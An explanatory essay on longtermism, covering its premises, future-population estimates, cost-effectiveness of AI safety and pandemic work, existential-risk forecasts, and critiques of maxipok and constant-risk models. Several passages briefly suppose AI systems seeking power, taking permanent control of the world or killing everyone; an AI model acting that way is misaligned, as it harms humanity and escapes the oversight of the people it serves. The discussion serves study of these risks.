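# Longtermism and Present-Day Causes: Pandemics, Nuclear War, AI Safety and the Pace of Technology

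## What is longtermism?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future should be a major moral concern today. Calls for long-term thinking about climate change or poverty usually cover a few decades, or perhaps a century, while longtermists have in mind thousands or even millions of years (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). The view developed among philosophers and in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how individuals can best help the world.

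### The three premises

*Longtermism*, an essay from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, bases the case for longtermism on three premises: people today should care how the lives of future individuals go, there could be a vast number of those individuals, and people today have some chance to affect their lives, including whether anyone gets to live them.

Defenders of the first premise often cite a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The child did not exist when the glass was left there, but that seems to be no excuse. Some economists would object that future benefits should be discounted, meaning reduced by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. Discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but it has odd results when applied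 to lives. 80,000 Hours calculates that at 3% a year, one person's suffering today would matter as much as the suffering of 16 trillion people in 1,000 years. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives a smaller example, in which a rescuer can spare either one person torture in a decade or two people the same torture in a century. It is hard to see why the earlier date should be a reason to save only one.

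The second premise rests on estimates, which are given below. Critics object most strongly to the third, because the effects of most actions become impossible to trace within a few decades. But the longtermist argument requires only that some actions have lasting and foreseeable effects, and longtermists usually give the example of preventing human extinction.

Longtermism does not require utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong no matter how much good they do can accept all three premises and still refuse to help the future through those acts.

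### Strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. A person can hold the weaker view without this one, for example by thinking that protecting later generations and curing the sick today are both major priorities and that neither far outweighs the other.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the claim precisely in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts at some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years after the decision. These decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause area is open to them, and which career an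 individual should choose. A cause area is a broad problem, such as pandemic prevention, to which donors or workers may give resources.

Greaves and MacAskill word the claim this way so that it compares options by what people can reasonably expect at the time of choosing. Showing that most of an action's consequences lie far in the future would not be enough. Suppose a town council has to choose between a park and a swimming pool. Either one will have consequences for a million years, by changing who meets whom and so who is born. But if the council has no reason to expect the pool's distant consequences to be better or worse than the park's, it should decide by the benefits to walkers and swimmers.

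So far the argument covers only which options are better. To address whether anyone is obliged to take them, Greaves and colleagues compare two cases at a pond. If a child asks a passer-by to wade in and fetch her football, he may decline, even though wading in might do the most good. He must wade in if the child is drowning, because the stakes are high and he would sacrifice little. They think that helping the far future is like the second case. A reader who doubts that can still agree with them about which options are better.

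### Where the idea came from

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did much to make the ethics of creating people a distinct subject. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Greaves and MacAskill name two precedents for their argument. A 2003 paper by Bostrom worked out what total utilitarianism implies about settling space, and Nick Beckstead's 2013 work argued from broader assumptions that humanity's long-term trajectory matters most.

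The outlook still had no name when the philosopher Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, so he and his colleagues looked for one. William MacAskill coined "longtermism" in 2017, as Steele (2022) recounts in *Longtermism*. His first definition was close to what is now called strong longtermism. By 2019 he was using the word for the weaker view, partly because he expected far more people to accept it. His book of August 2022 brought the idea wide press coverage and an endorsement from Elon Musk.

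### How many people might there be?

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. If the same ticket also had a one-in-a-million chance of winning £1 billion, its expected value would be £1,003, and nearly all of that would come from a prize the holder will almost certainly not win.

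Estimates of the future population are like the second ticket. Greaves and MacAskill take theirs from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021), which estimates how many people would live if humanity stayed on Earth, filled the Solar System or spread across the Milky Way. It makes each estimate twice, once for biological people and once with digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. The figures are powers of ten, so 10¹⁴ is a one followed by fourteen zeros, or 100 trillion.

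| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

For Earth, Newberry assumes that humanity has a natural lifespan of a million years, in line with other mammals, and uses a United Nations projection that world population will reach about 11 billion by 2100. Ten thousand centuries at roughly ten billion lives each makes 10¹⁴ lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so even this smallest estimate is a thousand times that number. For the Solar System, he multiplies Earth's population by two billion because the Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. Including digital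 minds raises the totals further because he assumes that each would need only about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

Newberry calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors, and one figure does look like a mistake. He says he calculates the Milky Way's biological population by multiplying the Solar System's by the number of stars, which is at least 100 billion. That should give about 10³⁰ lives a century, but he prints 10²⁵. Correcting this would only raise the largest estimates.

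Each row shows how many people would live *if* that scenario came about. To get an expected number, one multiplies each row by its probability and adds the results. As with the second lottery ticket, one unlikely scenario can account for almost all of the total. Suppose somebody is all but certain that humanity will stay on Earth, and gives a probability of just 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way. The first scenario adds about 10¹⁴ expected lives and the second adds 10³², so how she divides the rest of her confidence among the smaller scenarios hardly matters. Bad outcomes can't lower the total to the same degree, because the number of future people can't fall below zero. A 50% chance that no future people will exist only halves the expected number.

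Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴. They recognize that readers might distrust a conclusion that depends on tiny probabilities of galactic settlement, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the second of which excludes space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and colleagues also reach 10¹⁴, but by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. It is mildly reassuring that such different calculations agree, though both estimates would be much lower if humanity faced a serious risk of extinction in every future century.

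The Doomsday Argument is another objection, which applies to any very large estimate of the future population. If everybody who will ever live were lined up in order of birth, and 10¹⁴ people were still to come, everyone born so far would stand in roughly the first 0.1% of the line. Being so near the front would be surprising, so according to this argument the line is probably much shorter. Newberry answers that philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning works, and that a rival principle exactly cancels it: the more people there are in total, the more likely any given person is to be among them. He adds that the argument could at most set a starting probability, which evidence about species, stars and technology should then change. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on unresolved questions about probability.

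### Is extinction bad only for those who die?

Suppose a disaster kills all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. That would be terrible for them, but does it also matter that nobody will be born afterwards?

On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. Someone who holds this view counts both the eight billion deaths in a human extinction and the 10¹⁴ or more future lives that would never happen, provided those lives would have been good on the whole. The second loss is more than ten thousand times the first. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how acts affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so preventing new lives is not in itself a loss. The eight billion deaths are then all or nearly all of the harm.

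Parfit's broken glass example does not settle this, because the child in it will exist whatever anyone does, and the only question is whether she gets hurt. Someone can care a great deal about whether future people get hurt and still see nothing to regret if there are no future people.

80,000 Hours tries to draw out the other intuition, that it is good for more happy people to exist, by imagining a space traveller who finds a planet of happy, decent beings in the path of an asteroid. The traveller should deflect the asteroid for the sake of those now alive, but it also seems good that many more generations will flourish there. Person-affecting views face another problem, because if creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, it is unclear why a couple should prefer to have a child with a wonderful life over a different child whose life is barely worth living.

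The non-identity problem is a harder one for these views. In one example, a society can either store its nuclear waste cheaply, in which case radiation will cut short 10 million lives in 200 years' time, or store it safely and pay slightly higher taxes. The higher taxes would slightly change people's behaviour, and so which children they conceive. After 200 years, the two policies would have produced entirely different populations. None of the 10 million victims could complain that the cheap policy made them worse off, because under the safe policy they would never have been born, yet choosing the cheap policy still looks wrong.

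The total view also has an implication that is hard to believe. If adding good lives always makes the world better, then a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living must be better than a smaller population that flourishes. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. 80,000 Hours leans against person-affecting views but gives them some weight, which seems about right given that both sides have implausible implications.

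### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples of catastrophes short of extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a few survivors at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

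She also narrows the first half. Humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only premature extinction counts. And if our descendants evolve into a new species, or other intelligent and sentient beings replace us, that need not be a catastrophe.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A plague that killed a third of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if civilisation recovered within two centuries. A bloodless coup that put the world under one tyranny for ever would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one in this sense.

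Nobody living through such a coup could be certain it was permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that *in fact* destroys most of the future's value, then a coup whose tyranny falls after fifty years was not one. Greaves tentatively prefers to define the term by expected value, so that an event qualifies if it drastically worsens humanity's prospects, however things later turn out.

### What longtermism leaves open

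Someone can accept longtermism without knowing which causes to work on. 80,000 Hours distinguishes four broad approaches: reducing the risk of extinction, steering a surviving civilisation away from lasting bad values or institutions, doing research, and building up money and people for later use. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) considers others, such as faster economic growth and space settlement. Greaves and Tarsney observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and choices. They distinguish this minimal longtermism from an expansive kind that would apply much more widely.

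80,000 Hours judges that the biggest extinction risks come from advanced AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This is a claim about the current state of the world, and a longtermist could reject it without giving up any of the three premises.

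## Why does concern for the far future lead to work on present dangers?

Critics of longtermism point out that most acts have no foreseeable effect on the far future. A new hospital may serve a town for sixty years, but the town then replaces it with another, which it might have built anyway. Greaves and MacAskill call the general version of this worry the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected difference between two acts shrinks over time, fast enough that near-term effects usually decide which is better. They agree that this is true of some decisions, but argue that it fails when an act can change which of several lasting conditions the world ends up in.

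### Persistent states

A persistent state is a condition of the world that, once entered, tends to last for a very long time. Suppose the world could soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other. Anyone who can make the better state more likely can help the far future without knowing anything else about it, because that state would tend to last without further effort.

Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because there is almost no chance that humans would evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill argue that survival is persistent too, because if humanity avoided extinction in the near future, it could expect to last for a very long time, unless the risk stayed high in every later century. On the total view, survival is also far better than extinction if people's lives are good on average.

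Nobody can reverse an extinction, whereas a later generation can still cure a disease that an earlier one failed to cure. People can prevent an extinction in 2060 only by acting before it happens, so even someone who cared only about the year 1,000,000 would have to study the things that might kill everyone this century.

If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction has a large expected value. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or one million.

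### What $100 achieves

That multiplication shows only how much is at stake. Whether preventing extinction is a good use of money also depends on how much a given sum reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill compare several projects with giving out insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, one of the best-evidenced ways to save lives soon. Bednets save a life for about $4,000 on average, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future, though they admit that some more speculative project might beat it.

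Their estimate for pandemics runs as follows.

1. The chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next 100 years is 1 in 22,000. This figure comes from a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods and got answers between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method with the highest answer, which its own inventors thought flawed. They take the geometric mean of the other two, a kind of average that stops the larger number from swamping the smaller.
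2. Spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of that risk, or about 1 part in 2.2 million. The cost is at the extreme upper end of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected, and they meant the 1% to be very conservative.
3. The protection lasts for the whole 100 years and then stops.
4. There are 2.5 billion lots of $100 in $250 billion, so each lot lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.
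5. Multiplying by 10²⁴ future lives gives roughly 200 million lives per $100. With 10¹⁸ future lives the answer is 200, and with 10¹⁴ it is 0.02.

The same method gives the other rows of this table, which shows the lives saved, or the equivalent, for each $100.

| Project | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid tracking, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
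| Further asteroid tracking | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figures have the best evidence. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one at least ten kilometres across would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. Each further $100 does far less good than each $100 already spent, because the remaining chance of such an impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million and finding the last of these asteroids could cost $1.2 billion.

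For AI, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. It concedes that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. Yet under the paper's smallest estimate of the future population, AI safety is the only project still open to donors that beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. For anyone who accepts only that population estimate, the argument therefore rests mainly on the figure with the weakest evidence. The margin does leave a lot of room for error, since $1 billion would still match bednets if it prevented just one catastrophe in 400,000.

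These numbers describe conditions in 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill knew of only one major foundation that made AI risk a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. They say this neglect is crucial to their argument, because the first money spent on a problem usually pays for the most useful work. The last row would need to be recalculated for a later, better-funded field.

A longtermist who doubts the figures could fund research into which projects work instead of going back to funding bednets. A study could be worth more than any project now available if it had a fair chance of finding something much better and later donors or governments would act on its findings.

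### How likely is each catastrophe?

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are much higher than the ones Greaves and MacAskill use. They can also be compared with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 forecasters were experts on relevant subjects and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and Hadshar sets the superforecasters' answers on each hazard beside Ord's. In the table, the tournament figures are medians, and the experts in each of the first three rows specialize in that hazard.

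| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: global catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 4% |
| All hazards | 16.7% | 6% | 1% | 9% |

Estimates of the risk from natural hazards are far lower. Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 0.01%. The superforecasters put it at 0.0018%, and the risk from other natural causes at 0.0043%. Even on the superforecasters' figures, AI is about 60 times as likely to cause extinction as all natural hazards together, which is why longtermists mostly study human technology instead of asteroids and volcanoes.

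Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000, and global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so he would include a world in which AI systems had taken permanent control but left a billion people alive, which the tournament wouldn't count as extinction. His estimate also covers 20 more years. But definitions can't explain why the experts and superforecasters disagree with each other, because both groups answered the same questions.

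The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they also nearly agreed on the chance of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity, which the superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 0.85%. They seem to have agreed most about dangers with some history to learn from.

A follow-up survey asked the superforecasters and experts to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, existed by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so the groups must have disagreed about what such systems would do, not just when they would arrive. The forecasters' written arguments also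 reflect this disagreement. Some thought that killing people in remote places would be too hard and that humans would defend themselves, while others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert sample probably leaned towards people who already worried about extinction. It was also small, with 29 AI experts answering the question about extinction from AI and only a handful of biologists and biosecurity specialists answering those about pathogens. The superforecasters' record of good predictions about the next year or two may not carry over to 2100. Question wording can affect estimates even more than the choice of participants. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk by a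 factor of about a million. Nobody has checked how far this affects experts.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so those on AI in particular are now old. Newer figures exist for narrower questions. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. These figures do not estimate the chance of extinction.

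The cost comparison depends less than one might expect on which column is right. Even the superforecasters, the less worried group, put the chance of extinction alone from AI at 0.38%, above the 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. The superforecasters' figure for all pathogens together, 0.012%, is also higher than the 1 in 22,000 used in the pandemic calculation. Substituting it, with 10¹⁴ future lives, raises the result from 0.02 to about 0.05 lives per $100, twice the figure for bednets. But these probabilities don't show how far a given sum of money reduces the risk, which is the other half of the calculation.

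The forecasters did not think a low probability was a reason to ignore AI. When organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first when asked to divide an imaginary $50 billion as if nothing were already being spent. This suggests they had favoured AI more because they thought it was short of money than because they thought it was the greatest danger.

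### Other ways to help the far future

Extinction is one persistent state to avoid, and entrenched authoritarian rule is another. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian government that is first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. An AI police force could prevent rebellions, and an AI army could rule out coups. The leader could even hand power to an AI that shared the leader's goals, did not age and could copy itself. Such a regime might last as long as civilisation, and a huge number of people could live badly under it.

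Greaves and Tarsney are much less sure about the broader project of improving moral values and political institutions. Perhaps a world of democracies and a world of surveillance states are both stable, and campaigners today can influence which one we get. But huge numbers of people have tried to change values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, so one more campaigner may add little. There is also no clear reason why an improvement would last, whereas there is one for avoiding extinction. And anyone estimating the benefits must rely almost entirely on personal judgement.

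Saving money for later looks better to Greaves and Tarsney. A fund that earns compound interest could give future donors far more to spend. Because most donors are impatient, the world probably has too little charitable money set aside for the distant future. A government might seize the fund, its later managers might spend it badly, or people in a richer world might need it less. Greaves and Tarsney think these risks reduce the ideal amount of saving, but not to zero, which seems right as long as so few people save on this timescale.

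The economist Tyler Cowen argues for faster economic growth because a richer world now could make people better off in every later period. Greaves and Tarsney doubt this because growth on one planet probably has a ceiling. If humanity will reach the same level of welfare anyway, faster growth only gets it there sooner. Reaching the ceiling in 2490 instead of 2500, for example, would mean ten years of somewhat better lives and no difference after that. Faster growth might also reduce or increase existential risk, and they find the overall effect unclear.

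Settling space could change that reasoning. The universe is expanding, so the number of galaxies humanity could ever reach falls every year, and starting earlier would permanently increase the number within reach. Bostrom still holds that raising the chance that humanity settles space at all matters more than speed, which is again a reason to prevent extinction.

Some broad projects also reduce existential risk indirectly. Diplomats who prevent a war between great powers lower the risk from nuclear weapons, and better health systems in poor countries could detect a new pandemic sooner. Because most of these projects also help people in the near term, governments already spend heavily on many of them, and extra money may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney say that long-term forecasting and health systems in poor countries are still underfunded.

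"Minimal and Expansive Longtermism" concludes that most projects with a fairly solid longtermist case reduce risks from technology, with saving for later and space settlement as the most plausible exceptions. The standard argument supports minimal longtermism, the view that donors, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to these risks. Expansive longtermism adds that many kinds of projects would help the far future, that the far future determines the best option in nearly all decisions, and that this would stay true for decades even if the world spent vastly more on improving it. Minimal longtermism lets someone choose breakfast without thinking about the far future, but on the expansive view she should consider it, because a more nutritious meal might make her more productive and slightly raise economic growth.

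The two views could also lead to very different budgets. Greaves and Tarsney imagine that the world divides its whole income between consumption and reducing existential risk. They assume that each doubling of spending in either area buys the same benefit, so the value of the next dollar halves whenever spending doubles. The world now spends about 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk. If the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the ideal share is about 0.25%. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal share is about 71%.

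Greaves and Tarsney say that longtermists themselves put this ratio anywhere from 10 or less to 10,000 or more. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI is near the top of that range, at 4,000 times as good as bednets even with the smallest future population. Taking that estimate literally means either accepting the enormous budget it implies or explaining why the returns would fall faster.

### Is preventing catastrophe the only priority?

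Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good, impartially considered, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the rule can lead longtermists to make the future worse.

In its main example, terrorists will soon be able to make weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a powerful world government. But that government would permanently restrict freedom and diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without a world government. Refusing to form one then has an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99, while forming one guarantees survival but gives only 95. Maxipok implies that governments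 should form it anyway, because the principle includes the one point gained from greater safety but not the five points lost from a worse future.

A lasting one per cent change in the value of the future can matter about as much as a change of one percentage point in extinction risk. Maxipok would still be a good rule if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, an assumption the essay calls Dichotomy.

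One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and pursue it. But an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid hearing the arguments. Another defence is that value has an upper limit. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to the best possible, in which case most futures in which humanity survives could be close to it too. But suffering has no obvious limit, so bad futures would still differ greatly in value.

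The best use of matter and energy may also be thousands of times better than nearly any other, which would make every future that neglects it almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves open whether that is true. Even if it is, several groups with different values might divide space between them. If the group with the best values held 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, and giving that group a slightly larger share would raise that value without preventing any catastrophe. This objection to Dichotomy is convincing because it needs no theory of what is good, only the possibility that people will go on disagreeing.

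A defender of maxipok can still argue that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe wash out over time. The essay replies that AGI could make institutions permanent. A system that enforces a constitution could keep copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. Groups that settle other star systems might also keep them for good, if the distances between stars make attack too difficult. The essay presents this kind of lock-in as at least as likely as extinction this century, but offers no calculation to support that judgment.

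On this point it is closer to Greaves and Tarsney than it looks. They saw no clear mechanism that would make better institutions last, and AGI might provide one. If so, the value of political reform today depends heavily on whether AGI comes soon enough to make today's institutions permanent. Forethought proposes reforms of this kind: international limits on AI development to allow more time for thought, major treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and arrangements that stop any one company or country from controlling AGI.

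A longtermist who thinks that only the end of civilisation has permanent effects can't simply follow maxipok. If AI systems killed every human and then built a civilisation of their own, the civilisation that humans began would continue. She would therefore have to rank work on AI alignment (efforts to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) below work on dangers that could end civilisation altogether.

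## Does the argument survive if risk stays high or the future cannot be predicted?

The comparison with bednets assumes that if humanity avoids extinction this century, it can expect at least 10¹⁴ more lives. But humanity would also have to survive every century after that. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this makes preventing extinction far less valuable than many longtermists believe, and that the higher they think the risk is, the more it weakens their case.

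### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad starts from a simple model devised by Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying the value of each century by the chance of reaching its end, and adding the results, gives the expected value of the future:

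v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only 5v if r is 1/6, Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, and 999v if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's value, v, plus the expected value of the future beyond it, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The cut raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f·v, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the expected future in the same proportion.

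If r is 1/6, removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) raises the expected value of the future from 5v to 6v. The gain is one century of human life. Ten billion people might live in that century, so the benefit is huge, but it is far less than 10¹⁴ lives.

Persistent high risk would greatly reduce Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. They assumed that each $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹², which saves an expected 100 lives if the future holds 10¹⁴. If every century has ten billion lives and a one-in-six risk of catastrophe, surviving this century adds only 60 billion expected lives, and the same $100 saves 0.06. That is still about twice the 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on bednets, but pandemic preparedness would save only about 0.00001.

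Thorstad tries several changes to the model, but none of them makes reducing risk very valuable when the risk is high. Cutting this century's risk by a fixed 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when it is 20%. If each century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed, perhaps because humanity is spreading through space, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 49,950v at a risk of 0.2% and 4.5v at a risk of 20%. Even lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in every century would gain only five-ninths of v.

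### The time of perils

Ord does not expect the risk to stay at one in six. Like many longtermists, he accepts the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Suppose the extinction risk is 1/6 this century and 0.0001 in each later century. Surviving this century is then worth v + v(0.9999)/0.0001, which is 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by 1% raises the chance of survival by 1/600, so it gains about 16.7v, compared with 0.01v when the risk stayed constant. Almost all the value of preventing extinction now therefore depends on how dangerous later centuries will be.

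The danger also has to pass quickly. In this table from *High risk, low reward*, the risk is 20% a century until the perilous period ends, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

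Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe if she gets through the weekend, so she should spend heavily on surviving it. The other has to get through a whole year, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

### Why might the danger pass?

One hope is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. This would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from an AI system that had taken control of the Earth, or from terrorists able to infect everyone on Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light and they might have years of warning. But humanity will not have them for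 many millennia, and the argument depends on the perilous period being much shorter than that.

Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who has yet to learn prudence and patience, and who might learn them through better institutions. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk a thousandfold. He considers what would follow if countries acted as one. A country with 5% of the world's people would gain twenty times as many people to protect, and so perhaps twenty times as much reason to care about extinction. For India and China, which each have over 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Neither is close to a thousandfold. This is a weak argument, because uniting rival countries could also end the arms races that create some of the danger. His point about patience is stronger.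 Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters may reject any government that is much more patient than they are. (Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will buy more safety is a further reason for hope.)

The third hope is safe AI. An AI system that was far more capable than people and shared their goals might prevent pandemics and block dangerous AI systems for as long as it lasted. Thorstad sets this argument aside as too large for his paper. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023), a report from the research group Rethink Priorities, divides it into 18 premises. Some concern the present danger, such as the premise that companies will deploy AI systems that seek power. Others concern safe AI itself, which would have to deal with every other serious hazard, including war between great powers, keep its goals indefinitely, and never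 come under the control of anyone with bad aims.

If the 18 premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be about 0.0004%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration, since the premises are not independent. For example, an AI system able to remove other hazards would probably also be able to stop a hostile one. The argument also may not need all 18 premises, so the list is more useful for finding weak points than for calculating a probability.

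Longtermists do not need to be confident that the danger will pass. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.0001 after this century and a 95% chance that it stays at one in six, a 1% cut now gains about 0.84v, more than 80 times the gain if the risk were certain to stay constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism* acknowledges that the 5% is a personal judgement, but even Bernard's 0.56% would make the gain ten times as large as under constant risk.

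The reply also distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as holding nuclear arsenals. A transition risk comes with a change, such as the arrival of a new technology, and passes once the change is complete. If superintelligent AI either kills everyone soon after it arrives or never does, a model that repeats this danger every century overstates it. This is a good objection to assuming constant risk, but later inventions may bring new transitions, which Thorstad suspects will be more dangerous than today's.

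Uncertainty about the rate matters too. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable should put the chance of surviving that long at about 18%. In Thorstad's model, this uncertainty does not make a 1% cut in *all* of this century's risk any more valuable, because the gain is f·v at any constant rate. It does raise the value of a project aimed at one hazard, since the other hazards may turn out to be smaller than people fear.

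### Errors in published estimates

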